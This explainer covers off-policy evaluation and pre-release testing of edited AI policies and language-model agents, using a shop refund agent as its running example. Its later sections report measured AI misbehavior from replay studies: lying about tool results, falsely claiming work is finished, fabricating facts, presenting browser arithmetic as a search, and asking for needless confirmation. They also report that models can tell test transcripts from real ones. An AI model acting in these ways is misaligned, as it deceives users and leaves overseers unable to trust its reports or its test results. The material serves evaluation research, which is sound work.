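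The best guarded policy has an estimated mortality of 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for the clinicians' treatment. No patient was treated under the guarded policy, so its estimate is only as reliable as the method that produced it. With CQL, adding the guardian brought the policy's choices closer to the clinicians', raising the agreement score from 0.79 to 0.91, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.86% to 5.53%. The guardian may have ruled out some good treatments, or the 4.86% may have been too low because the unguarded policy often entered states where estimates are unreliable. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right.

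Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, studied patients whose hearts depend on a pump, where the aim is to reduce the pump's support safely. Their method trains a policy in a learned model of the patient and subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

penalty = λ · tanh(max(τ − log p(s′, a), 0)).

Here p(s′, a) is the estimated density of the data around the next state and the action. The penalty is zero if log p(s′, a) is above the threshold τ, and it never exceeds λ. Because the penalty depends on the next state, it discourages a familiar action that leads to an unfamiliar state.

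In simulated patients, no method was best on every measure. The guarded method by Yan and colleagues kept patients the most stable but largely failed to reduce the pump's support. Another cautious method changed the pump setting least and also did poorly at weaning patients off the pump. A policy that stays close to the usual treatment can therefore look safe on one measure while doing its task poorly.

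Tumay and colleagues also found that better detection of unfamiliar states usually led to better policies. On the hopping robot, however, policies trained with the best detector scored 95.5, about the same as with no detector, while those trained with the poorest scored 113.0. The researchers suggest that the poorest detector gave such low densities that the penalty was near its maximum almost everywhere, and that this extra caution helped. So a good policy is weak evidence that the method used to train it recognized unfamiliar states correctly.

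λ was chosen with a budget of 100 test runs in the simulator. A developer who tunes a conservative check this way needs rollouts of the new policy, which she had hoped to avoid by using the old logs.

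## Can off-policy evaluation score an edited policy from old logs?

Off-policy evaluation can score an edited policy from old logs if the edit only changes how often the agent takes actions already in the logs, and only at a few steps per rollout. It can't estimate how an agent behaves after a new kind of refusal, though some of its standard formulas still return a plausible number.

Off-policy evaluation aims to estimate the average total reward of the edited policy π from rollouts of π_b, the policy that produced the log. Most of these estimates are meant to match the true value, unlike conservative estimates, which are deliberately low. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one, because the log only has to cover what the evaluated policy would do.

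### Reweighting old rollouts

The oldest method, importance sampling, gives each logged rollout a weight that reflects how much more often the edited policy would have produced it:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/π_b(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁)/π_b(a₁ | s₁) · …

estimate = average of w · G over the log,

where G is the rollout's total reward. The full probability of a rollout also includes the starting state and the environment's responses, but these are the same for both policies, so they cancel. The developer therefore doesn't need a model of how customers respond. The cancellation fails if the edit changes the environment T, as a guardrail does.

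The earlier edit raises the share of refund requests answered with an identity question from 2% to 90%. Each logged request that led to a question therefore gets a weight of 0.90/0.02 = 45, and each request that the agent paid at once gets 0.10/0.98, or about 0.102. If 20 of 1,000 logged requests led to a question and 16 of those ended well, along with 882 (90%) of the other 980, the edited policy's estimated success rate is (16 × 45 + 882 × 0.102)/1,000 = 0.81. If one more of the 20 had ended well, the estimate would be 0.045 higher.

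Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many logs, but a single estimate can fall outside the possible range. If the log contained 30 identity questions instead of 20, with the same success rates, the estimate would be 1.17, above the maximum of 1. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts. This lowers the estimate to 0.81 but introduces some bias. With a single logged rollout, for example, the weighted estimate equals that rollout's reward, whatever the edited policy does.

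A per-decision version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions can't affect an earlier reward. This reduces noise when some rewards arrive before the end, but the shop scores each conversation only at the end, so the two versions give the same result.

All these formulas need the logged policy's probabilities. A developer who has kept the old model can compute them exactly by running the old and new weights on the same logged text. If people produced the log, she has to estimate the probabilities, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that this introduces bias. That paper still uses the per-decision form, which dates from 2000, to evaluate a retrieval system.

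### How quickly the data run out

Suppose the logged policy picks evenly between two actions at every step and the edited policy picks them 80% and 20% of the time. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. Their average is 1, but the average of their squares, the second moment, is

0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36.

If the steps are independent, the second moment of a rollout's weight is 1.36ⁿ after n steps, or about 469 after 20. A common rule of thumb divides the number of rollouts by this figure, so 10,000 logged rollouts are about as informative as 21 from the edited policy. A rollout with ten of each action gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with the favored action all 20 times gets about 12,000, so a few rollouts can dominate the estimate.

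An edit that changes one decision is much easier to evaluate. For the identity question, the second moment of the importance weights is 40.5, so 10,000 logged refund requests give an effective sample size of about 247. With the success rates above, the weighted estimate would have a standard error of about 0.025, which is precise enough to be useful. The second moment is always 1 plus the χ² divergence, which is also the basis of the penalty in conservative Q-learning, but the conservative estimate was not usable for this edit.

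Edits that change the wording everywhere are the hardest to evaluate from old logs. With a divergence of 0.01 per token, as in the earlier example, the second moment for a 1,200-token conversation is about 153,000, so 10,000 logs give less information than one new conversation. The developer could group messages by what they do, but the estimate would then depend on customers responding the same way to every wording within a group.

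Better formulas can only partly solve this. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the state is the entire history and reward comes only at the end, which describes the shop's agent well. For one logged rollout, the limit is

variance ≥ Σ E[w² · Var(V(next state))],

where the sum runs over the steps, w is the weight of the actions so far, and the last term measures how much the environment's next response changes the expected score. In the 80/20 example, suppose that conversations succeed 70% of the time and that the customer's first message and 20 replies contribute equally to the uncertainty. The best possible unbiased estimator would then get as much from 10,000 logs as from about 119 new rollouts. That is better than 21, but still a loss of almost 99%. To do better,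 a developer has to add assumptions, for example that some different histories are really the same state.

### Learning a value for the edited policy

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the weights by training a value network on the log. Each round of training moves the network's estimates toward

target = r + γ · Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′),

where Q on the right is the network from the previous round and the sum covers every action a′ in the next state. The final estimate is the average value of the edited policy's choices in the starting states. Fitted Q evaluation avoids the upward push of the maximum in Q-learning, but it remains open to extrapolation error because its targets still include guesses for actions that the log lacks.

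The method doesn't need the logged policy's probabilities, and its estimates usually vary less than those of importance sampling. But they can be biased, and Jiang and Li point out that the size of the bias is generally hard to determine from the data. After "refund refused", the network would estimate a value for a state that isn't in the log, so the log couldn't be used to correct the estimate.

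Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. Working backwards from the end of each rollout, it computes

estimate(t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · (r_t + γ · estimate(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)),

where ρ_t is the ratio π/π_b for the logged action, Q̂ is the learned value, and V̂ is its average over the edited policy's choices. The estimate starts from the learned value and uses the logged outcome to correct it. According to *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it is good if either the learned model is accurate or the logged policy's probabilities are known. To keep it unbiased, the developer has to train Q̂ on a separate part of the log.

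In Jiang and Li's tests on a simulated hill-climbing car, this method was more accurate than both ordinary and weighted importance sampling for all four policies. On a sailing task with random outcomes, weighted importance sampling matched it for two of the four. Neither task had gaps in coverage, and the logged policy on the hill chose uniformly among all actions. If the edited policy takes an action that the log lacks, V̂ includes a guess about that action and the correction never applies to it, so the method is no longer robust in either sense.

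State-distribution correction replaces the long product with one ratio per state:

ρ(s) = d^π(s)/d^π_b(s).

The ratio ρ(s) is how often the edited policy visits state s divided by how often the logged policy did. The estimate multiplies each logged reward by ρ(s) and by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action taken there. Levine and colleagues explain that this never has higher variance than multiplying the ratios for every action in the rollout, but that computing ρ exactly is usually intractable. Researchers train a network to approximate it, using the constraint that visits to a state must equal the rollouts that start there plus those that arrive from other states. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines ρ with a learned value function, so the estimate is accurate if either one is.

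The correction works well when many paths lead to the same state, as on a map. A language-model agent's state is its whole history, and only one path leads to each history, so ρ(s) equals the old product of ratios and has no advantage over it. The developer could shorten the state to a few facts, such as "identity confirmed, refund not yet paid". Many conversations would then share a state, but the estimate would be wrong if the omitted text affected what happened next. No ratio can correct for a state that the log never contains.

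### Which guardrails the log covers

Some guardrails keep the agent in situations that the logs cover. Suppose a guardrail removes an action that the base policy takes with probability p and silently lets the policy pick again from the rest. Each remaining action then has a weight of 1/(1 − p), and the forbidden action has a weight of 0. If p is 0.05 at each of 20 steps, about 36% of logged rollouts never contain the forbidden action. These rollouts all have the same weight, so the weighted estimate is their average score, and 10,000 logged rollouts give about as precise an estimate as 3,600 new ones.

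The log becomes less useful the more often the original agent took the forbidden action. If the shop's agent pays at once in 98% of refund requests and a guardrail removes that option, each of the remaining 2% gets a weight of 50. If the agent always paid at once in some situation, the log has no requests from that situation that can be reweighted.

| What the guardrail does | Does the log cover the result? |
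|---|---|
| Removes an action and lets the policy pick again silently | Yes, if the policy sometimes picked something else |
| Replaces an action with one that the base policy also took | Yes, but the weights are large if the replacement was rare |
| Replaces an action with one that the base policy never took | No |
| Returns a new refusal message | No |
| Pauses for a person's approval | Only if the log contains similar pauses |

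*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) explains why importance sampling gives no warning in cases like the shop's, where the guardrail returns a new message. The formula divides only by the logged policy's probabilities for actions in the log, which must be above zero, so an action missing from the log never causes a division by zero.

Suppose the guardrail would have blocked something in 5% of logged conversations, and the other 95% scored 0.90 on average. The developer could get any of these results:

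- **Ordinary importance sampling, with "receive a refusal" as an action, gives 0.855.** The blocked conversations get a weight of 0, so they count as failures.
- **Weighted importance sampling, with the same action, gives 0.90.** It leaves out the blocked conversations, which amounts to assuming that they would go as well as the rest.
- **Either form, using only the network's own probabilities, gives the old agent's score.** The guardrail doesn't change those probabilities, so every weight is 1.

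The true score could be anywhere from 0.855 to 0.905, depending on what happens after a refusal, and none of these calculations uses data on that. When scores can't be negative, the first calculation at least errs in a known direction.

The average weight is a partial check, since it should be close to 1 if the log covers the edited policy. In the first calculation it is 0.95, which reveals the missing 5%. But in long rollouts the weights can be so uneven that their average falls far below 1 by chance. The average can also be exactly 1 when the log has a gap, as in the third calculation, where the refusals are missing. It is more reliable to run the guardrail's rule over the old logs and count the blocks.

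### How the estimators compare in tests

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) made the broadest early comparison, now known as COBS, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 33 methods in eight simulated environments and ran each evaluated policy 10,000 times to find its true value. No method was consistently the most accurate. The best combined method, which switches between importance weights and fitted Q evaluation, came within 10% of the most accurate estimate in 30.0% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q evaluation alone and 4.7% for the best form of importance sampling.

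They also found that doubly robust methods, which many researchers assumed to be superior, sometimes did worse than a learned value alone. This happened when rollouts were long, the logged policy's probabilities were unknown, or outcomes were random. Every method failed on Enduro, a racing game with rollouts of 1,000 steps. None of the learned-value methods convincingly beat the average score in the log, which is the estimate a developer would get by assuming the edit changes nothing.

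They also compared two ways of making the task harder, starting from short rollouts and similar policies. Lengthening the rollouts made the estimates about 10 times less accurate. Increasing the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities made them about 100 times less accurate, even though the two changes were matched by the largest weight a whole rollout could have. A narrow edit that replaces an action outright may therefore be hard to evaluate even in a short conversation.

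DOPE, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses harder tasks, including simulated robots. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DOPE compares estimated and true values for policies saved at several stages of training. It measures the size of the error, whether the estimates rank the policies correctly, and how much reward a developer would lose by choosing the policy with the best estimate. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. If every estimate is 0.2 too low, the ranking is still correct, but a developer who requires a score of 0.85 would reject good edits.

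DOPE estimates the logged policy's probabilities from data. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and found per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimation more accurate than in DOPE's experiments. A developer who logs the exact probabilities has the same advantage.

These methods are old, but researchers still compare new ones with them. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses five methods from DOPE as baselines. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) builds artificial rollouts by joining shorter pieces, and compares its results with those of fitted Q evaluation, importance sampling, doubly robust estimation and density ratios. In the robot tasks, it evaluates ten policies trained to different levels of ability. Success on that test would be little evidence that the method can evaluate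 a guardrail that adds a new message, because the ten policies differ in how they choose actions while the environment stays the same.

### Why familiar ingredients are not enough

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that a network with a good internal description of conversations can still fail badly at estimating the value of a new combination of familiar elements. A refused refund would be such a combination if the log contained refund requests, apologies and identity questions but no refusal.

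"What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?" assumes that d known features describe each state and action, that the true value of every policy is a weighted sum of those features, and that the log covers all the features as evenly as possible. These assumptions are enough to estimate values accurately for a single decision. Over H steps, however, the paper shows that the number of logged examples needed can grow in proportion to (d/2)^H. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is ten billion examples, up to a constant factor.

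The proof uses an environment with d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears in the log. The special state's features are a blend of the ordinary states' features, scaled so that its value is √(d/2) times theirs. When a method estimates the special state's value from the ordinary ones, any error grows by the same factor. With this log, the method has to repeat this at every step, so an error at the last step is (d/2)^(H/2) times as large after being carried back H steps to the start. To keep the final error small, the developer has to measure the last reward very precisely, which takes an enormous number of noisy examples.

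The result comes from a deliberately constructed worst case. The paper also shows that the problem becomes manageable if the log closely resembles the data the edited policy would generate, or if the features can represent both the true values and every intermediate estimate the method produces.

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested whether large errors also occur in ordinary tasks. They trained an agent on each of six control tasks and used the last layer of its value network as the features. The log contained a million steps from the policy they wanted to evaluate, plus up to two million steps from random or weaker policies. To estimate the policy's value, they used a linear form of fitted Q evaluation and a related method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD).

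Adding data usually made the estimates worse. The errors of LSTD, with random data added, were:

| Robot | Typical true value | No added data | 0.5 million steps | 1 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

When fitted Q evaluation used data from weaker policies, its error was smaller than the true gap between the evaluated policy and the weaker one in only 5 of 24 comparisons, and it exceeded 1,000 in 9. These figures are favorable because the researchers picked the best setting for each method after seeing the true values, which a developer can't do.

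These errors arose because the extra data shifted the fit toward other situations, and repeated updates then amplified them. Missing data can't explain them, since at least a third of every log came from the evaluated policy. The researchers acknowledge that importance sampling would have worked well in this experiment if the correct weights had been known. Fitting a whole network instead of one linear layer might also give different results. Still, a developer can't assume that adding old logs to new ones will improve an estimate.

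### A lower bound as a release rule

A developer deciding whether to release an edited policy needs to know how far to trust the estimate. Thomas and colleagues use importance sampling to compute a lower bound on a policy's expected score that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Rare, enormous weights make it hard to get a useful bound. In their test on the hill-climbing car, with 20 steps and scores from 0 to 1, the weighted scores from 100,000 rollouts averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over two billion. Because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, depends on the largest possible value, it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000.

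Their solution is to cut off every weighted score at a limit c. Lowering some scores can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also valid for the old one. If Y is the score after the cut, n the number of rollouts and δ the permitted chance of error, the bound is

mean(Y) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √(2 · Var(Y) · ln(2/δ)/n).

A high limit c makes the second term large, while a low one removes too much of the average. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. In the car test, the best c was about 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

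The lower bound remains valid even if the log lacks some of the edited policy's actions, because scores can't be negative and the missing conversations count as 0. The shop can therefore use it to approve a guardrail without knowing what happens after a refusal. In the example above, the ordinary estimate was 0.855. With 10,000 logged conversations, the 95% lower bound is 0.845, just short of the required 0.85. With 100,000, it is 0.852 and the guardrail passes. Weighted importance sampling and doubly robust estimation don't guarantee a valid bound when actions are missing, because they can give the missing conversations a score that is too high.

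*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, builds a full release procedure around the bound. The procedure uses a fifth of the log to choose one candidate policy and tests that candidate once on the rest. If the lower bound meets the required score, it returns the policy; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It tests only one candidate because each extra candidate tested on the same data is another chance to approve a bad one by luck. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) addresses repeated use: if each round has an error chance of at most δ, the chance of at least one bad release after k rounds is at most kδ. For a developer who releases ten edits with a 5% limit on each, the combined limit is 50%, although the actual chance may be much lower.

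The guarantee also requires that future customers behave like past ones. When edits are large, the bound may require more data than is available. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) gives robotics as a field where the data requirement rules out exact bounds. Approximate bounds need less data but can be wrong more often than their stated error rate.

### The sepsis studies

The best-known warning about trusting such estimates comes from medicine. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented an "AI Clinician" that learned from intensive-care records how to dose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that its policy was better than the doctors' own decisions. Jeter and colleagues then examined its advice for individual patients and argued that some of the treatments were clinically unsound. Gottesman and colleagues warned that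 such estimates can depend on very few patients.

As a rough calculation, suppose a policy prescribes one particular combination of doses at each decision, and doctors choose the same combination 60% of the time. Over three days with a decision every four hours, they would match the policy at all 18 decisions in about one stay in 10,000. Only about two of the 18,923 sepsis stays that Yan and colleagues used would then have any weight in the estimate. A policy with some randomness in its choices spreads the weight over more stays, but the estimate then describes the randomized policy instead of the deterministic one.

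Voloshin and colleagues describe another problem with logs of human decisions, which more records wouldn't fix. Doctors, for example, may respond to things the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks. If doctors give high doses mainly to patients who look close to death, high doses will appear harmful in the data, and every estimator will tend to favor a policy that withholds them.

Researchers now often report estimates from several methods. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for instance, uses four, including fitted Q evaluation and weighted importance sampling, because their biases and variances differ. Agreement among them is some evidence against errors specific to one method, but all four can be wrong if the records omit something that influenced treatment.

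The shop's developer avoids the doctors' problem if a model produced her logs, because the logged text contains everything the model's choice depended on. She would have that problem with logs of human staff, who might have refused a refund because of something they heard on the phone that the logs don't include.

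## How can edited language-model agents be tested before release?

Developers can easily test an edited agent by replaying old conversations, but replay mostly shows how it behaves in states that the unedited agent produced. To learn what the edited agent does after a refund is refused, for example, they have to let it continue the conversation from there, first with simulated customers and then with a few real ones.

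### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI uses a form of prefix replay that it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, pick a random user message from a recent conversation with the old model, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next response. Another language model grades that response for 20 kinds of misbehavior. They use the share of bad responses to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release, then check the prediction by grading the released model's real conversations the same way.

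They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst predictions for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

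| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

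Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tool results roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. The shop's developer would want a similar prediction for her own agent, since telling a customer "your refund is on its way" after the refund was refused is also a lie about a tool result. But replay's predicted rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

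Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler ways to predict each rate: using the previous model's rate, and using difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Its advantage in predicting the rates themselves is less clear. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least that factor, but in only 3 of the other 9, and it was no more accurate on average. So replay is most useful when a new version behaves differently from the previous one, as an edited agent should.

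The GPT-5.4 results above use predictions registered on April 20, 2026, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The researchers had registered an earlier set on March 6, before the release, and then made the simulation more realistic. The earlier set was slightly worse on average than assuming no change, and its advantage over the difficult prompts could have been due to chance.

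### What replay leaves out

Replay estimates the average of

failure(s, a), with s drawn from d^π and a from π′(· | s),

where failure(s, a) is 1 if response a is bad in state s and 0 otherwise. The true rate after release averages over the new model's own states, d^π′, as in the performance difference lemma. Replay can therefore catch new behavior in old states. An automated search of replayed GPT-5.1 responses, for example, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release. But it can't show how the model behaves later in a conversation that only the new model would have started.

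Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method simulates only a single turn, so it may miss how users and the model adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions. To measure the error from using an older model's conversations, they replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.2 and on its own conversations. The two sets of predictions differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers suspect that the main cause was their software for generating responses, which they have since fixed.

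This is reassuring for ordinary chat, where users write much of each state and keep asking for similar things. But an average error of a factor of 2.5 can include a much larger error in a few states. Suppose the shop's agent makes a false promise in 1% of its replies in familiar states and in 30% of its replies just after a block, and 5% of all replies follow a block. The true rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. Replay on old conversations predicts 1%, which is off by a factor of less than 2.5, even though the agent is 30 times as likely to make a false promise just after a block as in familiar states.

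The GPT-5.4 comparison also involved successive models in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that replay would remain reliable after a sudden change in what a model can do. A guardrail that makes an agent refuse payments is such a change, though it removes an ability rather than adding one.

### Replay with public conversations

A developer without its own chat logs can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They sampled about 100,000 conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final response to each.

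WildChat is a harsher test of old states, because much older models wrote the earlier replies and people now use chatbots differently. For the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

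For misbehavior connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and few resemble an agent's work. The shop's developer could use WildChat to check whether a fine-tuned model has become ruder, but she would learn almost nothing from it about how the model handles refunds.

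### Coding agents with simulated tools

One response from a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, so regenerating even one response takes the new agent through many states that the old agent never reached. The new calls need results, but an unreleased agent with access to the real systems could do the damage that the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate an agent's tools. They took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to an agent based on GPT-5.4, and replayed the final response of each with GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the original run, a searchable database of past tool calls and results, and read-only network services. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the original run, so it could actually run many of the commands.

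To test how realistic the simulated runs were, researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one with the same opening and asked which was real. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

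A realistic result can still be wrong. A simulator could invent a believable error message for a command that would really have succeeded, and the judge might not notice. Williams and colleagues say that the original run helps less when the new agent takes a very different path, which is when the developer most needs the simulator to be right. They also don't compare the GPT-5.5 predictions with how GPT-5.5 behaved after its release. OpenAI has still continued to use such simulations. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the Astra model got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

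For the shop, giving the simulator access to the original run could hide the effect of the edit. In the log, the early refund call returned "refund issued", and a simulator that gives identical calls identical results would return that message again. The developer should therefore put the real guardrail in front of the simulator. The replayed response would then include the refused call and what the agent tells the customer next, but not the customer's reply or anything after it.

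### Learned world models

A world model goes further and simulates the whole rollout. It learns from logs how the environment responds to actions, the factor T in the probability of a rollout, and then takes the environment's place while the new agent acts. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* presents one called ADWM. At each step:

1. The agent reads the simulated observation, such as a web page, and chooses an action.
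2. The world model starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, which produces a list of 64 numbers that stands for the next observation.
3. A small network converts those numbers into a form that the agent's language model can read.
4. Other networks predict the reward and whether the task has ended.

ADWM estimates the agent's score as its average predicted reward over 32 or 64 simulated rollouts. It also nudges each new observation toward ones after which the agent's own later actions would be likely. This nudge would be unnecessary if the world model predicted the environment perfectly, since the agent already chooses its own actions. It could also make the simulated environment more favorable to the agent than the real one. But on one task, removing the nudge reduced the correlation between estimated and true rankings from 0.90 to 0.30.

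The tests covered four kinds of task: answering questions with a search tool, doing science experiments in a text game, doing household chores in another, and buying products in a simulated online shop. Each world model learned from 256 to 744 logged rollouts by other agents. It then had to rank five versions of a new agent, which chose a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. One further comparison pooled two agents, for ten versions in all. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the true one over six comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the reverse order:

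| Method | Average rank correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Learned value of the logged policy | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust estimation | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

These results are less impressive than they look. An agent that acts at random more often usually does worse, so ranking the versions by their share of random actions would probably have worked about as well as ADWM. The results are also uncertain because most comparisons included only five versions, and one 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The study didn't test whether the predicted scores themselves were accurate, which a developer who requires a score of 0.85 would need to know.

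### Would a world model fail in the same states?

A world model trained on the shop's old logs would probably make poor predictions where the guardrail acts. Every refund call in those logs led to "refund issued", so the model would predict that message again. ADWM makes this error more likely because it is designed to keep simulated observations close to the logged data.

The developer knows the guardrail's rule, so she could insert the refusal herself. But the world model might then treat "refund refused" much like "refund issued". The ADWM paper warns that a standard text encoder can produce similar representations for two observations that differ only by a negation, even when they lead to entirely different outcomes. ADWM trains its own encoder on the logs to avoid this, but the encoder can't learn the difference from logs that contain no refusals. The network that predicts rewards would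 also be prone to extrapolation error. If it learned that conversations with a refund call usually end well, it might give a high score to an agent that has just failed.

Nobody seems to have measured how large these errors are for language-model agents. The ADWM experiments don't cover agents whose behavior is entirely absent from the logs. A general language model playing the customer may do better, since its training text probably includes refused payments, but it could still be wrong about how this shop's customers react.

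### Correcting a model's scores

Replays and simulations produce far more responses than people can read, so developers usually have a language model score them. That judge may be wrong in ways that depend on what it is judging. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use human scores of an old model's responses to correct a judge's scores of a new model's responses. Their estimate is

average judge's score for the new responses + Σ wᵢ · (human score − judge's score) for old response i.

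The weights wᵢ add up to 1. Importance sampling would calculate them from the two models' probabilities for response i, but many companies don't reveal those probabilities. OTROPE instead converts each prompt and response together into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. It then weights the old responses to match the new ones using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. In the simplest form, each new response gives its share of the weight to the old response most similar to it. Xiang and colleagues use a version that spreads the weight more smoothly.

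Suppose the judge gives the shop's new replies an average score of 0.80, but overrates answers to identity questions by 0.10 and scores all others correctly. Answers to identity questions make up 2% of the old replies and 90% of the new ones. An unweighted correction subtracts 0.002, while the weighted one subtracts 0.09 and gives the correct score of 0.71.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. The aim was to estimate how often people prefer a model's responses to those of other models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge combined the scores of several small language models. The table shows the average error:

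| Model to evaluate | OTROPE | Best other correction | DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, mixed | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.228 |

The other corrections included importance sampling and doubly robust estimation, with estimated ratios because the true ones weren't available. OTROPE had the smallest average error on all four, but its errors varied a lot on the first two, with standard deviations of 0.046 and 0.077. An error of 0.05 could change whether an edit passes a threshold of 0.85.

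OTROPE corrects how responses are scored but does not correct for changes in which states the agent reaches. It assumes that both models answer prompts from the same source, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. It also requires the old responses to cover every kind of new response. Because the weights always add up to 1, the formula gives a number even when the most similar old response is about something else. For example, an apology after "refund refused" might match an apology for a late parcel. The developer can check for this by measuring the distance between each new response and its nearest old one, and can have people score the new responses that are far from all the old ones.

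### Sandbox runs and starts after a block

In a sandbox, the edited agent runs complete conversations with its guardrail on, but its actions have no effect outside the test. For the shop, the sandbox includes a copy of the order database, a payment system that moves no money, and simulated customers. *τ-bench* works much like this. The agent receives refusals from the real guardrail and has to deal with the consequences of its own replies.

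Simulated customers in a sandbox may be more patient or better informed than real ones, and the agent may behave differently because it detects a test. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and labelled nearly all of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about the same share of replayed ones. Sandbox runs that begin with real conversations may therefore be harder to recognise as tests.

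Most sandbox conversations will never trigger the guardrail. If it blocks something in 5% of conversations, only about 15 of 300 runs will include a block. The developer can save a lot of effort by starting runs just after a block, as in the earlier test for separating the causes of a failure, but this time using real logs. She takes each logged conversation that the rule would have interrupted, cuts it off at the first forbidden refund call, replaces "refund issued" with "refund refused", restores the database, and lets the agent continue with a simulated customer.

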